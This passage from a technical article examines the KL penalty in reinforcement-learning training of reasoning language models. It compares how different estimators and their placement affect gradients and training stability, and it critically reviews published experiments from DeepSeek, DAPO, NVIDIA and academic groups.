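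Hu and colleagues also cite the effort of tuning as a drawback of the penalty. Using it means choosing $\beta$, deciding where in the calculation the penalty goes and, in a long run, when to reset the reference model. Avoiding this work is a good reason to drop a penalty that does nothing, but it isn't evidence that the penalty has no effect.

### Training with and without it

Several models have reached high scores without a penalty. The 32-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, and DAPO's model scored 50%. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning run on the same Qwen2.5 model scored 47%. A KL penalty therefore isn't needed to reach that level from that starting point. We can't conclude from these scores that removing the penalty helped, because the runs also differ in data, algorithm and batch size. Both groups stress that they needed fewer training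 steps than DeepSeek, and Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* that steps aren't comparable when one run uses far more responses per step than another.

Hu and colleagues directly compared training with and without the penalty on their 7-billion-parameter model, using PPO. One version subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Another added it to the training objective as a separate term, as GRPO does. A third had no penalty. They judged the runs by accuracy on test problems rather than by training reward, because subtracting the penalty changes the reward itself. The tests were AIME 2024, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

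The run with neither version of the KL penalty had the best average accuracy, and its responses grew the longest. Hu and colleagues write that both versions slowed training.

In their setup, each step generated 64 responses to each of 128 problems, 8,192 in all, and the policy made only one update before the next batch. Clipping has no effect with a single update per batch, so the best run had neither of the two restraints described earlier, and its main protection against drastic change was a small learning rate. The single update also limits how far the result generalizes. *DAPO* makes 16 updates on each batch, so by the last of them the policy is training on responses generated by an earlier version of itself.

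The reporting is a greater weakness. Hu and colleagues show the outcome as curves, without final scores, and they don't give $\beta$ for either version. In the calculation above, the same change in the model could incur a penalty of 4.1 or 0.10, depending on $\beta$. If the penalty was strong, the experiment shows only that a strong penalty slows learning. They also don't mention repeating any run, and because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, a single problem changes the three-test average by about a point.

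The KL penalty in the reward may also have acted as a penalty on length. Hu and colleagues did not discount later tokens, so the per-token penalties add up over a response. At the same average divergence per token, a response twice as long receives twice the total penalty. In their runs, accuracy and length rose together, and such a penalty would have discouraged the longer responses.

A second comparison used a Llama 3.1 model that had already been through instruction tuning and further training on worked examples. The best setting again had no KL term in the objective. This comparison came from an earlier stage of the project with a different training setup, and the evidence is again a set of curves.

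Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, for 500 steps on about 23,000 mathematics problems, once with $\beta = 0.001$ and once with no penalty. They used the variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues proposed, which doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests was 53.37% with the penalty and 53.97% without it.

They repeated the comparison with two other rewards. One adds a bonus for responses shorter than the group's average. The other, which the paper proposes, adds a bonus for responses that are much more probable with the question than without it. This favours short and relevant answers.

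| Reward | Accuracy with $\beta$ = 0.001 | Accuracy with no penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 53.37% | 53.97% | +0.60 |
| Correct answer and length bonus | 52.64% | 52.82% | +0.18 |
| Correct answer and relevance bonus | 54.13% | 53.31% | −0.82 |

The three changes average −0.01 points, and the differences are so small that the change of sign hardly needs an explanation. Han and colleagues attribute it to the rewards, arguing that without the penalty, training pushes harder towards whichever part of the reward dominates, which in the last case is brevity. This could be right, since responses in that case shortened from 602 tokens to 560.

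The difference in the first row is 0.60 points. The tests contain between 933 and 5,000 questions each, and chance in which questions were included gives the difference a standard error of about 0.57 points. (This treats the two models' errors as independent. Both answered the same questions, so the true standard error is probably a little lower.) The difference is therefore about one standard error, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of 1.7 points.

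That calculation covers only the test questions. Two training runs with identical settings also produce different models, because they sample different responses during training. Han and colleagues report one result per setting, so the size of that variation is unknown. More than half of the gain in the first row comes from a single test, GSM-Symbolic, where accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.7%. Its 5,000 questions are school problems with the numbers changed, so they are not fully independent of one another.

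For a small model and a short run, a penalty of 0.001 probably changes accuracy by no more than a point or two, in an unknown direction. This agrees with the theory, which predicts almost no effect on the ideal solution at that value. It doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, who may have used a much larger coefficient, but it doesn't support the idea that removing a tiny penalty improves reasoning. Lambert warns in general that small improvements from changes to these algorithms often come from tuning or other differences between runs.

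These experiments also can't separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of how each team computed it, and the usual formula in GRPO has a known fault. Neither group trained on programming problems alone. Unit tests check answers differently from a comparison with a known number, so the results for mathematics may not carry over to code.

### What developers have chosen

| Recipe | Task | Starting model | $\beta$ | Stated reason |
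|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Reasoning tasks | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.001, with reference resets | Resets balance exploration and stability |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics and other reasoning | Qwen2.5 base models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 0 | Better scores, less computation and tuning |
| *DAPO* | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start |
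| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | A rule-based verifier has no unfamiliar text; saves memory and computation |
| Han and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen3, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3 models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | 0.001 | Preserves the starting model's abilities |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Mathematics, code, tool use and general tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 after training on specialists' outputs | Differs by domain; weak or 0 can suit mathematics | Domains benefit from different strengths |
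| Rastogi and colleagues | Physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | Not enough GPU memory |

Only one of these teams set the KL penalty to zero because of its own comparison. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues for the claim that dropping the penalty may improve performance. The four recipes without a penalty are therefore not four independent findings that zero is best.

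DeepSeek's later paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), keeps the KL term in the objective, with a corrected formula, but reports that the best strength varies by domain. For some domains, "such as mathematics", a weak penalty or none can give better results. The researchers could observe such differences because they trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of work with tools, and then one model on everything together. The paper doesn't give the coefficients or scores, name the domains that needed a stronger penalty, or report whether programming does better with a weak or a strong one.

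Their finding fits Liu and colleagues' argument. For general tasks, DeepSeek scored responses with a language model that follows a grading guide, so the old worry that the model will learn to mislead a learned judge fully applies there. The finding may also reflect something else about mathematics, such as how much a model has to change to get better at it. If DeepSeek left out the penalty for mathematics within the combined run, the model was still not unrestrained as DAPO's was, because all the domains train the same weights and a penalty on the other prompts would still have held it back.

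Three of the four recipes in the table that set the penalty to zero started from Qwen2.5 models that had not been instruction-tuned. Lambert agrees on Interconnects that the penalty is unnecessary for such models, because they have to change a great deal to become reasoning models. He thinks it could still help when training starts from a model that already follows instructions, and researchers at NVIDIA have made a similar argument.

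The distinction between base models and assistants is less clear for Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues gave several base models mathematics questions with no added instructions or formatting. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question, while base models from other families often just continued the text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included question-answer pairs in the pretraining data. Much of the evidence that base models need no penalty comes from Qwen2.5 models, which already behaved partly like assistants before reinforcement learning.

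Rastogi and colleagues started with GPT-OSS-20B, a model even further along in training, which OpenAI had already trained to reason and answer questions. They ran about 6,000 steps without a KL penalty, and the resulting model beat the original on their examination tests. But they used other methods to limit how far the model moved from its starting point. LoRA left 99.85% of the parameters unchanged, and whenever progress stalled, they averaged the latest weights with earlier checkpoints to keep training stable.

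## How the penalty is computed, and why that changes the results

Training software can only estimate the divergence in the KL penalty, and teams use different estimates and put them in different places. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore apply very different penalties, and one version applies no penalty on average.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, far too many to sum over exactly. Summing over only the next token is feasible, because both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. But the usual methods use only the token that the policy sampled.

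Let $r$ be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Two estimates are common:

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

John Schulman, PPO's lead author, described both in a 2020 blog post. Summing either one over a response's tokens gives an estimate for the whole response.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true divergence on average. In the earlier two-token example, training raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9. There, $k_1$ is 0.59 when the policy samples A and −1.61 when it samples B, and $k_3$ is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimators average 0.368, the exact divergence.

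The extra term in $k_3$, $r-1$, averages zero and is included to cancel noise, which it does very well while the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, the true divergence is 0.0050. $k_3$ is then either 0.0044 or 0.0058, while $k_1$ is either 0.095 or −0.105, a spread about 150 times as wide. If the policy instead gives A a probability of 0.9, the two estimates are about equally noisy.

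Developers also choose where the estimate goes. In RLHF they usually put $k_1$ in the *reward*. The software computes $k_1$ as a plain number, subtracts $\beta$ times that number from the reward, and trains on the result. GRPO puts $k_3$ in the *loss*, the formula that the software differentiates to decide how to change the weights.

### Why a correct estimate can give the wrong gradient

It seems natural that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence should give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that it generally doesn't. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the weights affects it in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the policy produces that response. For an unbiased estimate $k$, the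 full gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla k\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

A KL estimate $k$ in the loss contributes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$ to the gradient, because the software can't differentiate through the random draw, while an estimate in the reward contributes only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$.

For $k_1$, the reference model's probability is a constant and disappears on differentiation, which leaves $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Its average is

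$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, each update lowers the probability of whichever token the policy sampled, however likely the reference model thought it was. In the two-token example, sampling A lowers the log-odds of A by 0.1 units and sampling B raises them by 0.9, but the policy samples A nine times as often. The pushes cancel on average and only noise remains. The whole gradient must then come from $\mathbb{E}[k_1\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, so $k_1$ in the reward is correct.

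When $k_3$ is used in the loss, its average gradient at each token is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to policy. This is why GRPO's ideal solution differs from the exponential formula. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. The average gradient comes entirely from the term $r-1$, which was meant only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by a constant leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased but multiplies the average gradient by the same constant, so removing the term eliminates the penalty.

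A third estimate, half the square of $\ln r$, gives 0.285 in the two-token example, where the true value is 0.368. Differentiating it nevertheless produces the correct gradient on average.

### One token under four versions

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5, but training has reduced that probability to 0.01 in the policy. If the policy then samples the token, a KL penalty should raise its probability again.

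Here $r$ is 50. The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so with $k_3$ in the loss, training raises the token's log-probability with a weight of $49\beta$. With $k_1$ in the reward, the weight is $\beta\ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$. These weights can be compared directly with the advantage. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, $k_3$ in the loss gives a weight of 1.96, which is larger than the advantage of 1.73 for a single correct response in a group of four. When $\beta$ is 0.001, the weight is only 0.049.

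When the policy has made a token more common, $k_1$ in the reward instead pushes back harder than $k_3$ in the loss. If the reference probability is 0.01 and the policy's is 0.5, $k_1$ pushes the token down with a weight of $3.9\beta$, and $k_3$ with a weight of $0.98\beta$. The downward weight of $k_3$ in the loss can never exceed $\beta$. For a token that the reference model would write once in a million times and the policy now writes half the time, $k_1$ gives $13\beta$ and $k_3$ still gives about $\beta$. GRPO's version therefore raises the probability of abandoned tokens much more strongly than it lowers the probability of new ones.

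The table gives the weight that each version of the penalty puts on the original token, which has probability 0.5 under the reference model and 0.01 under the policy. A positive weight raises the token's probability. The last column gives the results Shah and colleagues report from training language models with each version.

| Version | Weight on the token | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
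| $k_1$ in the reward | $+3.9\beta$ | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | $-\beta$ | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $-45\beta$ | Correct gradient minus that of the opposite direction | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $+49\beta$ | Opposite direction, token by token | Stable |

### Training with each version

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They sampled five responses per problem and tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every response came from the current policy, so none of the differences in these runs came from outdated data.

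In theory, $k_1$ in the loss should behave like training with no penalty, but the Llama runs were unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on which Qwen runs were unstable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term adds enough noise to disturb training. That noise is proportional to $\beta$, so it is odd that Llama was unstable at 0.05 but stable at 0.1, and chance may have played a part.

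Runs with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed at every $\beta$, some of them completely. Shah and colleagues attribute this to bias and high variance, and the algebra suggests a more specific reason. Because $k_3$ is never negative, subtracting it from the reward lowers the reward for any sampled token whose probability has changed, including one that the policy has already made too rare. The resulting gradient is the correct one minus another term, and near the reference model the two almost cancel. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 in the two-token example, the subtracted term is twice as large as the correct gradient (0.40 against 0.20). The penalty then pushes the policy further from the reference model, and this push grows with $\beta$.

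The two stable versions differed in accuracy. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored higher with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, by an average of 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. These gains are relative, so a 6% gain would raise a score of 50% to 53%.

Shah and colleagues also put the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient with either $k_1$ or $k_3$. In 150-step runs on Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, both versions outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone, as did $k_1$ in the reward alone. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to one formula or one lucky run.

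But these comparisons hold $\beta$ fixed, and the same $\beta$ restrains the policy more under some versions than others. With both stable versions, a lower $\beta$ gave higher accuracy, so a version that restrained the policy less at a given $\beta$ should score higher, whether or not its gradient was correct. Shah and colleagues found that the divergence from reference to policy stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss. This is expected, because that version minimises something close to this divergence, but it is also consistent with $k_3$ restraining the policy more. They say their measurements don't yet explain the difference in accuracy.

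Tang and Munos compared the versions at equal divergence by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and plotting training reward against the divergence from policy to reference. The correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves, while training with $k_1$ in the loss took more divergence to reach the same reward. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. This is plausible, because the two directions barely differ for small shifts. For example, when the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, both divergences are 0.0050. Much of the gap that Shah and colleagues found might close if each version had its own best $\beta$.

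The choice clearly mattered when the two models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. With $k_3$ in the loss, the divergence barely fell. Using the correct gradient at each token reduced it, and using a gradient for the whole response reduced it faster.

That last improvement comes from accounting for how each token affects later ones, which penalties in the loss usually don't do. A token can be likely under the reference model and still lead into a passage where the two models' probabilities differ greatly. A penalty in the reward can penalize the earlier token for that later difference. A token-by-token penalty in the loss penalizes each token only for its own change in probability, so even with the right formula it gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

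### Responses from an older policy

When a recipe makes several updates on each batch, all but the first use responses from an older policy. Suppose the token in the example had a probability of 0.02 under the old policy and has a probability of 0.01 under the current one. The batch contains it twice as often as fresh responses would, so each occurrence should count half as much. The standard correction multiplies each term by the *importance weight* $\rho$, which is the current probability divided by the old one, or 0.5 here. Clipping uses the same ratio.

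GRPO applies this weight to the reward part of its objective but not to the KL term. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission and replaced $k_3$ with $\rho k_3$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same corrected term.

The correction does more than adjust for old data. The weight $\rho$ itself depends on the policy, so the software differentiates it too, and the product rule gives

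$$\nabla(\rho k_3) = \rho\left[(r - 1 - \ln r) + (1 - r)\right]\nabla\log\pi_\theta = -\rho\,\ln r\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The terms that contain $r$ alone cancel, leaving the gradient of $k_1$ in the reward at that token, multiplied by $\rho$. On the first update after sampling, $\rho$ equals 1, so the penalty has the same value as before, but the weight on the example token falls from $49\beta$ to $3.9\beta$. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the weight is $2.0\beta$.

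*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a practical reason for the change. The uncorrected weight has no upper limit when a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so noisy updates can build up and degrade the policy's later samples. If further updates on the same batch lowered the example token's probability to 0.001, the uncorrected weight would be $499\beta$ and the corrected one $0.3\beta$. The paper calls the corrected gradient unbiased. This is true for the divergence at each token, but the penalty term still leaves out a token's effect on the rest of the response. DeepSeek introduced the correction along with three other measures for stable training and reports no run that tests it alone.

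### What explains the gains of Regularized Policy Gradient

Zhang and colleagues built the importance weights into a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), which they presented at ICLR 2026. RPG covers both directions of the KL divergence and several ways of writing the loss. Their main result is a gain of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on the AIME competition problems. For example, when they trained Qwen3-4B with an 8,000-token context, one version of RPG finished at 50.7% on AIME 2025, and DAPO finished at 44.7%.

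The versions behind the main result have a correctly computed KL penalty, which DAPO lacks, but they also use a new loss with its own clipping. Comparing them with DAPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The clipping, called RPG-Style Clip, limits how much an importance weight can magnify an update and handles responses with negative advantages separately.

The penalty is probably too small to explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. At that value, even a token whose probability had fallen from 0.5 to 0.01 would get a corrective weight of only about 0.0004, while the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by around 1. They also update the reference model during training, which keeps most ratios closer to 1 and makes the penalty even smaller.

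Their results for different versions of the penalty support the same conclusion. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the methods with the new loss finished at 12.1%, 11.3%, 12.3% and 12.1% on AIME 2024 under four forms of the divergence, compared with 7.6% for DAPO. If the form of the penalty were driving the gain, the four scores with the new loss should differ more.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B with the same divergence from policy to reference and the same $\beta$, but different losses and clipping. The version with the new clipping scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 at the end of training. The other scored 45.4%, below DAPO's 54.4%, although its KL term also had the right importance weights. With the divergence in the opposite direction, the two losses gave 59.1% and 59.4%, so the new loss doesn't always help. On a test this small, differences of a few points could come from chance.

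Zhang and colleagues varied the clipping limits, tried a $\beta$ of 0.001 (which did worse than 0.0001), and ran one version without updating the reference model. But neither their paper nor *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares the corrected KL term with GRPO's original one while keeping the loss and clipping fixed, so neither shows how much the correction itself changes the results.

### Which penalty did the earlier experiments remove?

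When an experiment finds that training works better without a KL penalty, the meaning of that result depends on how the comparison run computed the penalty. If that run used $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty had no effect on average and only added noise. If it used $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty pulled very hard on tokens whose probability the policy had reduced to nearly zero. Poor results with that penalty would be only weak evidence against a correctly computed one.

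Reports often don't make clear which KL penalty was used. Tang and Munos found KL estimates in the loss in two widely used open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published methods of several research groups. Shah and colleagues list the settings in three other training libraries that put $k_1$ in the reward. Because implementations differ, a reader can't identify the penalty from a "KL coefficient" alone.

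Hu and colleagues tested the penalty in the reward and in the loss, and found that both slowed training. If their reward penalty used the plain log-ratio, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, its gradient was correct, so a faulty formula can't explain why it slowed training, though an excessive $\beta$ could. Their loss penalty is harder to interpret because $k_1$ and $k_3$ behave so differently there. Han and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, which usually uses $k_3$ in the loss. At their $\beta$ of 0.001, even that penalty is mild for most tokens, which fits the tiny differences they measured.

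Two results favour a weak penalty, or none, even when the formula is right. In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, again using responses from the current policy. Training without a penalty did better than all four versions at $\beta = 0.1$, including $k_1$ in the reward. This $\beta$ is a hundred times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, so the result doesn't rule out a small penalty. With outdated responses, however, the two stable versions outlasted training without a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimator and still reports that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

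## Whether the penalty keeps training stable

The accuracy comparisons so far mostly cover runs that finished as planned. A run can break down partway, and the team loses the training done since its last good checkpoint. A penalty that lowers accuracy by a point could still be worth keeping if it prevents these breakdowns.

### How a run breaks down

The average reward rises unevenly in a stable run. When training fails, the reward drops within a few steps, or the responses grow to the length limit because the model repeats itself and never stops. The model then keeps getting worse, because it generates the next batch, which contains fewer correct responses to learn from.

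One cause of instability is old data, meaning responses generated by an earlier version of the model. Making several updates on each batch produces some old data. Asynchronous systems produce even older data, because some machines keep generating responses while others update the weights. This saves waiting time, but the responses arrive several updates late.

GRPO corrects for old data one token at a time, using the ratio $\rho$, so small differences per token can compound into a large error over a whole response. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token response now has 0.99 times the probability it had at sampling. The current policy would be about 23,000 times less likely to produce that response, yet GRPO would still give each token 99% of its full weight. Weighting the whole response by the product of its token ratios would be correct on average. But a response whose tokens all had a ratio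 of 1.01 would then get about 21,000 times its normal weight, and a few such responses would dominate the update.

Data can also be off-policy before any update takes place. Teams usually sample with an inference program built for speed and update the weights with a separate training program. The two programs do the arithmetic differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* treats this mismatch as a second source of off-policy data, besides the delay.

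Clipping doesn't limit the effect of every mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. Suppose the sampler gave a token in a wrong response a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, so the ratio is 10. The clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. Because the wrong response has a negative advantage, the smaller term here is the unclipped one, and the update pushes the token's probability down ten times as hard as it would if the two programs agreed.

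Unlikely tokens make this instability worse. When the policy samples a token with probability $p$, the update changes that token's score (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.999 for a token at 0.1%, so one rare token can move the weights about a hundred times as much as a common one. With fresh data this averages out, because the policy seldom samples rare tokens. With old data, a batch can contain many tokens that the current policy would rarely write. Repeated updates can also lower such a token's log-probability without limit, although they can't raise it above zero.

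### NVIDIA's three-week run

The best-known defence of a small penalty comes from a long training run at NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's solutions. They call their approach prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained the model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and a program computed all the rewards. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

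They set $\beta$ to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, and put $k_3$ in the loss. They made four updates on each batch, with clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.4 above. They also used what they call a *hard reset*, which replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. They reset when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, whereas DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps.

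| Run | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again at a steady response length |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Responses suddenly lengthened as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Lower reward for responses that did not end properly | Responses shortened a little, and gains levelled off |
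| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per problem instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per problem | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end of training, average scores had risen by 13.9% in coding and 14.7% in mathematics, although the paper's results section gives 15.7% for mathematics. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8%, partly because training corrected the answer format. The starting model had put its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, but the puzzles required a different marker.

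The run shows that a small model can keep improving for a long time with a small penalty. Because there was no equally long run without a penalty, we can't tell whether the penalty made this possible. The paper compares $\beta = 0.0001$ with $\beta = 0$ only to measure entropy collapse.

Training also broke down twice with the penalty on. When the team extended the first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In the third run, the model began repeating itself. A KL penalty is a poor defence against repetition, because language models usually give a high probability to continuing a passage that already repeats. If the reference model gives each repeated token a probability of 99%, 8,000 of them add only about 80 nats, which is a penalty of 0.008 when $\beta$ is 0.0001. The team fixed the repetition by changing the reward instead.

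Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model draws less likely tokens, also affected stability. At 0.6, reward and competition scores fell early in the first run. At 1.2, training was steadier, and the reward started lower but ended higher. These tests used the same default settings, including the penalty, so the penalty alone didn't make the low-temperature run stable.

### What the resets repaired

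*Scaling Up RL* explains the resets by saying that, as the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL term may dominate the loss and shrink the updates. But the updates depend on the gradient, and the penalty's share of the loss is a poor guide to that. On the first update after sampling, the advantages within each group cancel, so the reward part of the loss averages close to zero and even a tiny penalty can make up most of the total. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the penalty's gradient is usually negligible.

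The exception is $k_3$ in the loss, which has no limit on how strongly it pushes up the probability of tokens that training has made much less likely. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.00005 and the policy samples it anyway, the weight on this push is about 1, as large as a typical advantage. That token also adds nearly 10,000 to the estimated divergence, enough to raise the average over a 5,000-token response by 2 nats per token. A few tokens like this could produce the sudden spikes in measured KL divergence that the team reports before some of the resets.

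The resets may therefore have fixed a problem that the penalty helped to cause. Just after a reset, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero. If training had become unstable because the policy was not kept close enough to the old reference, removing the pull towards that reference should not have helped.

The optimiser is another possible explanation. The team used AdamW, which sets the direction and size of each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. After a stretch of bad updates, those averages can keep moving the weights in the wrong direction, and a hard reset clears them. Every hard reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser state, and several also came with new data, a new reward or more responses per problem. The paper has no run that resets only the reference model or only the optimiser, so the effect of replacing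 the reference model remains unknown.

### Does the starting checkpoint matter?

The NVIDIA team accepts that dropping the penalty often suits base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. They argue that a model that can already write coherent reasoning, as theirs could, still benefits from a penalty. This is plausible, since a bad update could damage the reasoning ability such a model already has, and the model needs to change less. But they didn't train a base model for comparison.

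Results from Shah and colleagues suggest that the age of the data matters more. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on the MATH problems without a penalty, training was stable with fresh responses, which served as their baseline, but unstable with responses ten updates old. Their instruction-tuned Qwen3 model followed the same pattern on other tasks, doing best without a penalty on fresh data but becoming unstable without one on old data.

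The fresh and old runs also differ in algorithm, batch size, response length and training software, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of age. The comparison does show that a base model can need a KL penalty and that a tuned model can train without one.

### Training on old responses

The runs on old data are the strongest evidence for the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained asynchronously on responses that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old, and set $\beta$ to 0.005. The reference model was the starting model throughout. Each run lasted up to 350 steps, with 16 responses per problem and up to 4,096 tokens per response.

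Training was stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. It was unstable with no penalty, with $k_1$ in the loss, or with $k_3$ in the reward. The two stable versions were also stable on MATH at a delay of ten updates, where $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final scores.

The version with $k_1$ in the loss failed, although it used the same $\beta$ and reference model as the two versions that worked. Unlike them, it does not systematically pull the policy towards the reference, which suggests that this pull helps keep training stable.

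With a $\beta$ of 0.005, the penalty is small for a single token but not for a whole response that has gone wrong. If a policy starts to write, with near certainty, tokens to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000, each token adds 11.5 nats, or a penalty of 0.058 after multiplying by $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the reward, the total penalty for 18 such tokens exceeds the reward for a correct answer. The penalty can therefore have little effect on ordinary learning and still heavily penalize a policy that starts to produce nonsense.

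Shah and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. They don't say which performs better. A run without a penalty has no reference model to reset, so the claim presumably means that the penalty lowers performance somewhat where training is stable anyway, and that resets restore it. If so, the goals of stability and performance conflict somewhat, because after each reset the penalty no longer counts the drift up to that point.

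### A collapse that a tiny penalty prevented

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. They found that training could easily collapse without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), but didn't with a small one ($\beta = 0.0001$). They suggest that the nature of these questions may be responsible for the collapse.

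Their evidence is one pair of curves for the format reward, which is 1 when a response uses the required tags and 0 otherwise. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, and the task is neither mathematics nor code. The best-performing models were trained without a format reward, so the curves must come from another training setup. Still, Liao and colleagues' unpenalised run collapsed even though they used LoRA, which Rastogi and colleagues relied on partly because it changes so few weights. This suggests that LoRA may not be enough to keep training stable without a penalty.

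It may seem odd that a coefficient of 0.0001 could prevent anything. The formula offers one possible answer, since Liao and colleagues also used $k_3$ in the loss. Consider a token that training keeps pushing down with an advantage of $-|A|$. With fresh data, the average downward push on its score is $\pi|A|$, which fades as the token becomes rare. The average upward pull from the penalty is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi)$, which doesn't fade. The two balance at

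$$\pi = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{|A| + \beta}$$

If a token has a probability of one half under the reference model and an advantage of −1, the penalty offsets the advantage when the trained model's probability for that token falls to one in 20,000 with $\beta = 0.0001$, or to about one in 400 with $\beta = 0.005$. With $\beta = 0$, nothing offsets the advantage at any probability above zero. The penalty therefore sets a lower limit on the probability of tokens that were likely under the reference model, such as the opening tag of a required format.

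With a floor of one in 20,000 and the 14 responses per question that Liao and colleagues used, the token would appear at a given position about once in 1,400 questions. A rewarded format might eventually recover at that rate, but slowly, and the pair of curves isn't enough to distinguish this mechanism from luck. The calculation also can't explain why training is stable with $k_1$ in the reward, because that penalty sets no useful floor at such small coefficients.

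### Holding the policy near the latest snapshot

A KL penalty can also keep a policy close to a more recent version of itself than its starting point. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to transform strings of zeros and ones. The reward was 1 if the entire output was correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO made several passes over each batch, with clipping and a KL penalty of 0.04. There was no pretrained model to serve as a reference, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch.

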